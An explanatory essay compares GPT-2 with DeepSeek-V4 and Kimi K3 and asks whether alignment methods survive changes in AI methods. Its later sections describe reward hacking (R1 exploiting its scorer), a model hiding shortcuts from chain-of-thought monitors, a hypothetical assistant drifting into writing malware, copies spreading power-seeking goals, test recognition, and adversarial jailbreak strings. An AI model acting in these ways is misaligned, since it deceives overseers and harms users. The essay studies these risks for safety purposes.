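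| Feed-forward layers | One network for every token | 384 experts, of which each token uses 6, plus one that all tokens share | More parameters for the same computation |
| Residual connections | One stream of numbers | Four streams with controlled mixing | Better results without unstable training |
| Optimizer | Adam | Muon for most parameters | Faster, steadier training |
| Number format | 32 bits per parameter | 4 bits for most parameters | Less memory |
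| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 33 trillion tokens, with much mathematics, code and long documents | Broader knowledge and skills |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | One million tokens | The model can work with whole books or codebases |
| Post-training | None | Examples, reinforcement learning and distillation | The model follows requests and reasons at length |
| Tools | None | Calls to search engines and other programs | The model can act and see the results |

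The rotation works on pairs of numbers. If the network rotates a query at position i by the angle iθ and a key at position j by jθ, their dot product depends on position only through the difference i − j. GPT-2 had to learn each position separately.

Muon changes how training turns errors into adjustments. The raw adjustment to a grid of parameters is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon evens out the strengths, so each step also makes progress in the weaker directions.

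The change to attention saves the most computation. In GPT-2, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek alternates two kinds of layer that need less. *Compressed sparse attention* merges every four tokens into one entry, and a small scoring network selects 1,024 entries for each token to attend to. *Heavily compressed attention* merges every 128 tokens, and each token attends to all the merged entries. For a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 entries and the second uses all of its roughly 7,800. Each token also attends to its nearest neighbours uncompressed. At this length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed.

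In post-training, DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then with GRPO. It merges them by distillation, training one model to copy the specialists. This model writes an answer, the specialist computes its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the merged model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

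V4 keeps much of GPT-2's design. Both models are stacks of attention and feed-forward layers trained in pretraining to predict the next token, although V4 is also trained to predict one token further ahead. Their parameters stay fixed while people use them. Their depth is also similar, with 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 and 61 in V4-Pro, although V4-Pro has about a thousand times as many parameters.

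DeepSeek says that V4 keeps the transformer architecture. It also admits that it kept many "components and tricks" to reduce risk, which made the design complicated, and it hopes to simplify later models to the essentials. Some of the differences in the table may therefore turn out to be unnecessary.

### How much the small changes have gained

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he heavily revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes tried to add up the improvements to language models. Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm, warned that he wrote it quickly and is no expert on the topic. He thinks changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself and the correction of its training recipe, have made training less than about 10 times more efficient, or roughly 30% a year.

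Byrnes reached this number by assigning a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 to five other refinements combined (based on the ablations by Gundlach's group), and two to everything else. The last factor is a guess, and an earlier version of his post put the total at only 3 to 5.

He treats other progress separately:

- Long inputs. The original transformer stored separate keys and values for every attention head, which used too much memory on long texts. An early fix shared one set among all the heads but made the model worse, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Byrnes thinks this was very important but doesn't know how to measure it.
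- Hardware use. Engineers can make an early, careless program perhaps 20 times faster, but there is a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
- Data. Companies pay experts to write training examples and use large models to teach small ones.
- Changes that efficiency doesn't capture, including human feedback, long reasoning, images and tools.

He suspects that company estimates count some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, falls to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then returns to 60%. The company may count the recovery from 40% to 60% as a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But it already counts the extra chips as growth in compute, and it uses its chips no better than before it bought them.

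As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and costs about $73 to train. Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 had cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggested a possible breakdown of the saving into factors, which the last column converts to shares on a logarithmic scale.

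| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit that total and says he didn't check them in detail. The hardware factor has the best support, since it extends Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by about 30% a year. The data factor may depend on the benchmark, because Nanochat is trained on educational web pages, which should help more on tests of knowledge than on predicting ordinary text.

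Genewein and colleagues say that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small changes that accumulate, rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Nanochat partly supports this claim. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100, and no single one accounts for most of that. But nanochat is still a transformer, so the example can't show how much the transformer itself contributed.

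Byrnes instead thinks that researchers working on one method quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and that further large gains come from doing something else. If so, small improvements to the language model will run out rather than add up to a new paradigm. But his tally is weak evidence for this because he leaves out human feedback, reasoning and tools, which changed what language models can do far more than any reduction in compute did.

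### The ship of Theseus

Plutarch reports that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed over whether it remained the same ship. That puzzle is about a single object, but a similar one arises about kinds of system, such as whether a language model of 2026 is the same kind of system as GPT-2.

If being the same kind of system means having the same parts, the two models are mostly not the same kind, though this depends on how we describe the parts. Both have attention layers, normalization and an optimizer, but nearly all of these work differently. Requiring identical parts would also make GPT-2 a different kind of system from GPT-1, since OpenAI moved the normalization step and enlarged the vocabulary and the input length. The lecture slides *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners GPT 2* (2025) describe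 these changes. A test this strict would find a new kind of system every year, so it wouldn't help us identify the important ones.

In 2025, Gundlach's group trained a retro transformer from old parts, much like Hobbes's second ship, which was built from the planks removed from the ship of Theseus. The retro transformer's scaling exponent was close to that of the modern version. By that measure, most of the replacements since 2017 left the transformer the same kind of system.

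If sameness depends on function, the answer is mixed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both predict the next token, but V4-Pro also fixes 80.6% of the real software bugs in the SWE-Verified benchmark, a task for which nobody would have used GPT-2. One set of parameters could then belong to two kinds of system. V4-Pro solved 31.7% of the problems from a February 2026 mathematics contest when it answered directly and 95.2% when it reasoned at length, but it would be odd to say that a user changes what kind of system it is by choosing a setting. Judging by function would also make nanochat the same kind of system as GPT-2, whatever its parts, because it does equally well on one collection of tasks.

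Descent is the most permissive criterion for calling two models the same kind of system. DeepSeek made V4 by modifying V3 and kept V3's mixture-of-experts framework. V3 built on earlier published transformers, as GPT-2 did. But researchers also developed the transformer from recurrent networks with attention. If descent were enough, LSTMs and transformers would be the same kind of system, and no architecture would ever be new, because every architecture builds on earlier work.

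The last answer uses theory, and treats two systems as the same kind if one explanation covers both. Chemists similarly class substances that look very different as acids. This answer is the closest of the four to the concept test and probably the best one for this question, but AI has little theory to apply. For example, DeepSeek says it doesn't sufficiently understand why two techniques that stabilised V4's training work, one of which caps extreme values in the activation function. If scaling laws count as a theory, Liu and Gore's finding that the exponents hardly depend on a transformer's details suggests that many versions of the transformer are the same kind of system.

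A theory can also show that a design differs from earlier ones in a way the theory doesn't cover. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) tries to explain a model's abilities by how its layers access earlier information. The theory covers how models use earlier parts of a text. A version revised after the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, adds that K3's layers can also use the outputs of earlier layers, selected with attention scores, and that the theory doesn't cover this. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning writer, notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the change improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the training cost. The size of a gain therefore doesn't show whether a change needs new theory, and even a hundredfold saving can fit an existing one.

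### No single step is the shift

The sorites paradox makes it harder to say whether many small changes produce a new kind of system. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step should leave a heap even when one grain remains. Likewise, a new activation function, a different optimizer or a longer input doesn't on its own turn a language model into another kind of system, so it seems that all of these changes together can't either.

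One reply is that being the same kind of system is a matter of degree. Suppose a language model goes through fourteen changes, and each version keeps 95% of the previous version's resemblance to the original. The last version then keeps 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, of that resemblance, though nobody noticed a break. Nobody knows how to measure such percentages, but the example shows why it is a mistake to infer that the first and last versions are alike because consecutive versions are.

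The same arithmetic limits what small gains in efficiency can do. Fourteen gains of 1.2× would multiply to about 13×, and the ablations suggest that real gains overlap, so the total would be smaller. Even 13× is much less than the advantage Gundlach's group estimated for the transformer over the LSTM at the scale of 2023 models, so by the trend test the one large change still counts for more than the many small ones.

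Judged by what the system can do, many small changes can add up to more than the sum of their separate effects because they affect one another. An agent working on a long programming task needs to call tools, reason about the results and remember what it has tried. DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning each time the user sent a new message, so it had to work out again where it was in the task. V4 keeps all its reasoning during such tasks, which is practical because its attention mechanism needs less computation and can handle a million tokens. Longer inputs and better tool use both look like engineering, but together they let the model do work that neither would make possible alone. The sorites argument fails here because it considers each change separately.

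### How people have drawn the line

Bets force people to say in advance what counts as the same kind of system. In a public wager that comes due on 1 January 2027, the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle bet on the transformer and another computer scientist, Sasha Rush, bet against it. The proposition, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in language processing.

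The answer depends on what "like" means. On the prediction market Manifold, one trader asked whether hybrids such as Jamba would count, and another sold a bet against the transformer after deciding that companies would stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. Manifold's traders put the chance at 64% in a copy of the page from April 2026. A few months earlier, 19 forecasters on Metaculus had put it at 98% (*Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, 2024). The gap may reflect different readings of "like" as much as different expectations about AI, though few people took part on either site.

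Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not the Barnett who catalogued pretraining innovations), wrote a much fuller definition of "transformer-like" for Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a question about whether the best model will still fit that description. The design must have self-attention with several heads, feed-forward networks that work on each position separately, and position encoding. He allows new activation functions, normalization, optimizers and position encodings, approximations such as sparse attention, extra recurrent or memory layers, and outside tools. DeepSeek-V4 easily meets this definition, since he permits almost every architectural change in the table.

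Kimi K3 is harder to classify. Raschka explains that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a kind of linear attention, and that the model has no position encoding at all. Linear attention comes from leaving out softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. The output for token t is then

(q_t·k₁)v₁ + (q_t·k₂)v₂ + … + (q_t·k_t)v_t = S_t q_t, where S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value. The network no longer has to keep every earlier key and value, because the table S holds a running summary that stays the same size however long the text gets, as in a recurrent network. So by removing one function from the transformer, researchers brought back the running summary that its designers had dropped in 2017. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's earlier paper on the method, describes the summary as "finite-state RNN memory" and reports that a model mixing such layers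 with full attention outperformed one that used full attention throughout.

When Moonshot released K3, its other 24 layers still attended to the whole text. Raschka adds that in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, those layers attend to at most 2,048 selected positions for each token. No layer in K3.1 Pro attends to the whole text, although any earlier position can still be selected.

A fixed-size memory of B bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ different texts, so a model that relies on it alone can't reproduce an arbitrary passage that takes more than B bits to write down. Attention avoids this limit by storing something for each stretch of text. Whether memory grows with the text is therefore a better criterion than most, because it marks a difference in what a system can do in principle. The table compares this criterion with Barnett's definition and with the one in Manifold's *Will the first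 AGI be a transformer model?*, which requires attention to do most of the mixing of information between tokens and counts linear attention as attention.

| System | Barnett's definition | Attention does most of the mixing | Memory grows with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | No, if position encoding is essential | Yes | Yes, in 24 of 93 layers |
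| Mamba, without attention layers | No | No, unless it counts as linear attention | No |

Read literally, Barnett's definition requires a position encoding that Moonshot dropped, so K3 fails it. This is the wrong reason to fail, since the recurrent summaries in three quarters of K3's layers are a larger departure from GPT-2, and Barnett would apparently allow those. K3 meets the definition based on mixing only because that definition counts linear attention as attention. Otherwise, attention would do the mixing in only 26% of K3's layers.

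Mamba has a fixed-size summary and no attention, yet its designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, showed in 2024 that a family of such models is mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention. Someone who calls K3's recurrent layers attention therefore needs a reason to exclude Mamba. Traders also asked about Mamba in a similar Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, set up by the AI researcher Leo Gao. Gao had said he would rule in the transformer's favour if the result was too close to call, which puts the burden of proof on the new architecture.

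The outcome of real bets could soon depend on these distinctions. In August 2026, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reported that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, fourth among 580 models and less than three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. The companies with the three higher-scoring models don't publish their architectures. If one of them adopted a hybrid similar to K3's, the judges would have to decide what the model contains and what "like" means.

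### Whether evolutions can add up to a shift

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm, which large communities are already pursuing, from shifts, which they expect mainly when evolutions reach their limits. This distinction works for a single change, since longer memory is clearly an evolution and computing with analog hardware a shift.

The line between a modified language model and a new kind of system becomes less clear as evolutions accumulate. A system could replace the transformer with a Mamba-like architecture, use most of its training compute for practice on artificial tasks, and keep learning after release. Genewein and colleagues discuss all three changes as evolutions. This system would share almost nothing with the language-model recipe, although no single change would have counted as leaving it.

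They could answer that their distinction is about forecasting. Researchers can foresee evolutions and estimate their effects, whereas a true shift is nearly impossible to predict, and many predictable steps together are still predictable. That is a good reason to keep the distinction, but it makes the distinction a version of the surprise test. It also means that an idea's classification can change over time. If a large laboratory began training leading models on analog chips and others followed, the same idea would change category.

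The line between a shift and an evolution can be fine. They list building in "explicit representations of world models", meaning a system's internal picture of how its surroundings behave, as an example of a shift, but adding robust internal world models to agents as an evolution. A developer might start with the evolution and make the representations more explicit with each release.

DeepSeek uses the word "paradigm" more freely. It calls scaling compute at run time a new paradigm. It also lists online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data, among the "future paradigms" that V4's long inputs could help it explore. Genewein's group calls much the same step an evolution, although the two groups seem to expect similar systems.

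## Whether alignment methods carry over when AI methods change

For alignment researchers, it matters more whether the methods that keep today's models honest and harmless would still work on a model that keeps learning than whether online learning is an evolution or a new paradigm. Under the transfer test, whether an advance is fundamental depends on whether existing alignment methods still work after it.

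A change in AI methods can break an alignment method partly or completely. For example, a steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it more truthful. A vector made for one model is useless in a model with a different design, but the procedure for making such vectors may still work there. If the procedure fails too, the principle behind it, that some behaviours correspond to directions in a model's activations, may still hold. A new system could therefore make every existing tool obsolete while researchers still know how to build replacements, and that knowledge is more useful the more time they have to build them.

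### Christiano's argument that the details matter little

In a 2016 essay, Christiano listed the details he thought would make little difference to alignment proposals: architectures, optimization strategies, auxiliary training objectives and tricks for making training less noisy. He suggested first finding any approach that works for some setting of these details, then asking how sensitive it is to changes in them.

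He also estimated how much researchers could lose by not knowing which kind of AGI will be built. Suppose each possible kind needs a completely different approach, and researchers work on the most likely kind, which has probability p. On average, a fraction p of their work turns out to be useful, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most 1/p times as efficient, or four times if p is 25%.

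This limits the average loss. If p is 25%, there is a 75% chance that none of the work applies, and researchers may not get a second attempt. The argument also assumes that researchers can already describe the most likely kind of AGI. Christiano's list leaves out whether the system keeps learning while people use it, which probably matters more for alignment than anything on the list.

### Why a new paradigm might make current work useless

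Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's alignment methods work because language models learn most of their behaviour by imitating people. In his partly invented example, an untrained model would get a hard mathematical proof right with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

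Feedback training therefore only has to choose among behaviours that the model already has, which Byrnes compares to "a gentle thumb on the scale". For example, suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behaviour is kind and would stay kind, 1% is kind only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 39% is rude or incoherent. Rewarding kindness removes the 39% but favours the other two equally, so their ratio stays at 60 to 1. Byrnes thinks rewarding success on difficult tasks makes the ratio worse, because deception sometimes succeeds. He saw this as a reason to worry more about language models as developers use more reinforcement learning, and they have since expanded its use a lot.

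The AI Byrnes expects next would learn its behaviour from rewards, without imitating text, so the ratio would not start out favourable. Developers might train a second model to recognise good behaviour and use its scores as the reward. Byrnes thinks a powerful learner would find loopholes in the scores, or learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. DeepSeek had a mild version of this problem when R1 learned to exploit the model that scored its answers, and DeepSeek responded by keeping that part of the training short. Byrnes argues that short training isn't an option for a system that has to learn everything from rewards.

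Byrnes also doubts that researchers would have time to adapt. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability in two years or less, and that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train it to human level. He calls the alignment of AI before that shift "a lesser problem". One commenter objected that a weaker version would probably come first, perhaps combined with language models, and would give researchers something to test. Byrnes answered that adding imitation would hinder such a system. This disagreement is probably the most important one for the transfer test, because a method that needs a year of rework is still useful if researchers have a year to do it.

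John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the field. In early 2022 he wrote that AI's next paradigm was less than five years away, and pointed to Chris Olah's interpretability team, which had spent years working out what the parts of image networks do and then had to start again almost from nothing when transformers took over. A reader replied that the team's idea of circuits, groups of connected components that do an identifiable job, had carried over well. The team's work on induction heads, published that year, supports the reader's point. Its way of studying networks was still useful for transformers, though its findings about image networks were of little use.

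Wentworth wants researchers to look for principles that would still hold if AI methods changed. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that symmetries in the laws of physics imply conserved quantities. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics. He doesn't think alignment has found an equivalent. According to *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, he once guessed that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one.

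*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes a stronger position, arguing that nobody would study the hand-written opponents in a shooting game from around 2000, or a network that recognises handwritten digits, to learn which algorithms a language model uses. This is fair for algorithms, but some findings about weaknesses have carried over from one kind of AI to another. In 2013, researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make an image network misclassify it. Ten years later, Andy Zou and colleagues used a related search method to find strings of characters that made chatbots answer harmful requests.

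### What today's methods take for granted

The table lists common alignment methods, what each one assumes, and the technical change that would undermine it.

| Method | Assumption | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback from people or models | Pretraining has already produced mostly acceptable behaviour | Learning behaviour from rewards alone |
| Evaluation before release | Users get the system that evaluators tested | Changes to parameters or memory during use |
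| Interpretability tools | Researchers know which parts to inspect, and the parts stay the same | A new architecture, or parameters that keep changing |
| Reading written reasoning | The model has to write down its steps, and does so honestly | Long calculations inside the network, or training that penalises what the model writes |
| Removing dangerous material from pretraining text | The model can't learn that material later | Learning after release |
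| Supervision by a weaker AI | The supervisor can judge a sample of the work | An agent whose decisions depend on months of its own experience |

Only one of the six rows involves a new architecture. This supports Christiano's claim that alignment depends weakly on architecture, but it also shows how much alignment depends on details missing from his list. Four of the rows involve systems that learn or remember things during use.

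The last row comes from Byrnes. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a new company, and a weaker AI checks one decision in a thousand. To judge that decision, the supervisor has to understand the reasons built up over those six months, so checking one may take almost as much work as checking them all. Learning what the stronger AI knows might also change the supervisor in the ways developers worried the stronger AI would change.

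### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

Some alignment researchers think much of the alignment work on language models would help even if a different kind of AI were the first capable of taking over. They assume this AI would be at least as capable as current models but not vastly superhuman, and that people could train it to do particular things.

- *Behavioural tests* should carry over unchanged, because they depend only on what goes into a system and what comes out. This includes tests for dangerous abilities and for pretending to be aligned.
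- *Experiments with deliberately flawed models* should be easy to repeat. For example, researchers have trained language models on tasks where cheating works, to see whether the models then misbehave in other ways. They might even be able to reuse the same tasks.
- *Sparse decomposition*, which breaks a network's activity into many components of which only a few are active at once, has a reasonable chance. Any general system needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task.
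- *Honesty training*, such as rewarding a model for confessing what it did wrong, might carry over, though there is less reason to be confident.
- *Research on written reasoning* would carry over worst, since the new system might not write any.

The main weakness of this argument is that a test can run on a new system without measuring the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter users might not predict anything about a system that learned in another way. Researchers would have to check each test against the new system's actual behaviour, which is hardest for the most dangerous behaviours because they can't wait for examples.

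Language models could also help indirectly, by monitoring the new system or assisting the people who align it. Byrnes expects this to add little, because he sees language models as useful research tools rather than independent researchers. He wrote that in 2025, before language models proved several famous open conjectures. The proofs weaken his case only somewhat, because a mathematical proof is easier to check than an alignment proposal.

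### The same tool on two architectures

A few experiments have tested transfer directly. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tried three tools designed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another modern recurrent network:

1. Researchers make a steering vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations on pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers.
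2. The *tuned lens* translates the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, to show how the prediction develops.
3. Simple probes read the correct answer from the activations of a model that developers have trained to give wrong ones.

The study reproduced the transformer findings for all three. It also introduced a version of steering that acts on the running summary a recurrent network keeps as it processes a text. Transformers have no such summary, so the recurrent design gave researchers an additional place to intervene.

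Work on individual circuits takes more effort to transfer. A well-known study of GPT-2 traced how the model completes sentences like "When Ada and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Ada". *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) partly worked out the equivalent circuit in Mamba. One layer moves information about each name forward by one position, a little like the first step in forming an induction head. Two models can therefore do a similar task through different mechanisms, and a map of GPT-2's attention heads doesn't show where to look in a model without attention.

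All these models learned to predict text written by people, so the experiments change the architecture but not the source of the behaviour. They support Christiano's view on architecture but don't test Byrnes's claim. AlphaZero comes closer to a test because it learned chess without imitating human games, and the AI Byrnes expects would be more like its successor, MuZero, than a language model. In 2021 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. So at least one interpretability method works on a system trained only by rewards, though reading a system's concepts doesn't give researchers a way to give it the right goals.

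### Models that keep learning after release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how companies release models today. They train a model, freeze its parameters, evaluate it and then deploy it. They release each update as a new version, which they can evaluate again. Because the parameters are frozen, a test result from January still describes the model that people use in March.

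The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that adjusts its parameters whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over six months, it learns techniques for attacking software from security researchers who discuss them legitimately. Many users also object to its refusals, most with good reason. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to refuse less. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 users who object are honest. The other 50 are also satisfied when CodeBot gives in, so its feedback contains no sign that it should ever have kept refusing.

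Small steps make the change hard to notice. Suppose that each day's update makes CodeBot comply with one in a thousand of the harmful requests it still refuses. A daily test of 500 such requests would find about one new failure every two days, which could easily pass for noise. After 180 days, CodeBot would comply with about 16% of them. The Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it strays. The comparison has to be with that version because the change since the previous day is too small to detect reliably. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of an existing model, requires the same comparison in a simpler case. Evaluators have to establish what changed from the starting point as well as how good the final model is.

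A model that learns from its interactions also learns from continuous testing, so it might come to recognise the tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. The Initiative sees more promise in monitoring the model's internals. If researchers had identified 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features were still there, and perhaps detect a loss before the model's behaviour changed. But interpretability methods describe fixed networks, and there are no mature tools for following a feature through a million updates.

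The AI researcher Stephanie Chan makes a similar point about training in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that post-training on feedback also assumes a single, static base model. Safety training is stored in the same parameters as everything else a network learns, so new learning can overwrite it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that this kind of forgetting is one reason today's models are largely static. A method that prevents it will probably make continual learning practical and may also protect safety training, though it might preserve useful skills without preserving refusals that users dislike.

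*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings can change what a model with frozen parameters does from one session to the next, and recommends testing the system as people use it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds that a system can look safe at every turn while risk builds up over a long interaction, and that misleading text saved in its memory may return later as if it were established knowledge. People can delete a bad memory, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from parameters, as in CodeBot's case. To separate the effects of memory from those of the parameters, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests comparing copies of a system whose memory is frozen with copies whose memory updates.

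### How learning could change a model's goals

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways a model's goals might change as well as its skills.

First, when an agent learns at work, the developer no longer chooses the training data. Companies can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but at work the agent learns from whatever is rewarded there. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and an agent could too. The article cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while hiding signs that an AI had written it.

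Second, an agent might reorganise its values by thinking about them. Some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who treat those intuitions as special cases of one principle, maximising welfare. An agent with conflicting instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest might similarly decide to rank one above the others. An agent that learns can keep such conclusions and act on them later, while a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends. Other researchers doubt that agents would go beyond questioning their strategies to question their basic goals.

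Third, goals could spread between copies of a model. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusions can reach the rest. Goals that include gaining influence over the future would spread most easily, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on.

According to the article, these risks are much more serious if the updates are unlimited and unreadable than if the agent writes notes in plain language that people can inspect and erase. By its estimate, companies are somewhat unlikely to sell agents with unlimited updates to the public, but they might use them internally, and open models with the same abilities could follow.

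Learning after release would also help alignment in some ways. Developers could correct a failure soon after it appeared, and readable memories would give them more to monitor. *Foom & Doom 2* adds that a model with frozen parameters may apply its training wrongly to new situations and repeat the mistake indefinitely, while a system that keeps learning from a reward gets corrected after its first mistake. For such a system, applying its training wrongly matters mainly when an action can't be undone, such as building another AI, or when the system deliberately avoids the experiences that would correct it.

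Freezing a model is also not enough to make it safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. It does not settle when a system trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is safe. Current methods may therefore depend on models being frozen, which makes testing possible but does not make a system trustworthy.

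### Written reasoning as a safety property

Reading a model's reasoning is a newer safety method than the others, and a change in AI methods made it possible. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about forty colleagues from companies, universities and government institutes described the opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If a model works through a task in ordinary language, a person or another model can read the text and notice a plan to cheat or cause harm before the model acts.

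They gave two reasons why this can work. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write out intermediate steps, because its fixed depth limits how much it can work out silently. On easier tasks, models often write down their intentions even though they don't have to. The first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model's habits. But it applies only to tasks that are too hard to do silently, and some harmful acts are easy enough to do that way.

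The group called the opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning harder to read, as happened to some extent when R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Developers could teach models to write acceptable-looking reasoning by rewarding it. New architectures might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The group asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release the models.

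The second danger has already occurred. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

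The third danger could come from a straightforward improvement. If Core Automation, Tworek and Anil's company, finds an architecture that no longer needs long written reasoning, its models might answer faster and more cheaply, but monitors would lose their main source of evidence. Changes to memory could have the same effect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that a model able to read and write an unreadable memory without producing text could reason silently for any length of time.

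### When new engineering and new safety problems come apart

Mamba is a large engineering change with a small effect on alignment methods. It does not use attention, but the three interpretability procedures still worked and behavioural tests need no changes. Similarly, DeepSeek-V4 replaces most of GPT-2's parts, but an evaluator who only sends prompts and reads answers would not need to know which kind of attention the model uses.

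Small changes in method can also undermine safety work. A company could take an ordinary transformer and run one more training step after each conversation, using code that it already has. The step would add no new architecture and could reuse an existing training objective, so it would not count as new under the method test. But users would no longer be guaranteed the model that evaluators tested. Google's misapplied penalty was an even smaller change, and it made a safety method less reliable within a single training run.

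A new method can also help alignment. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed what developers train models to do, which makes bad behaviour more likely by Byrnes's argument. It also led models to write out long reasoning that people can read. The change weakened one safety method and made another much more useful under the transfer test, so a single verdict on whether it was fundamental would leave out most of what alignment researchers need to know.

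How closely two AI methods are related is a poor guide to whether alignment methods will carry over from one to the other. On the evolutionary tree that Alexander drew for Astral Codex Ten, Mamba split from today's chatbots at about the level of the transformer, while a transformer that learns from every conversation would be one of their closest relatives. Yet alignment researchers would probably have less trouble with Mamba than with the transformer that keeps learning.
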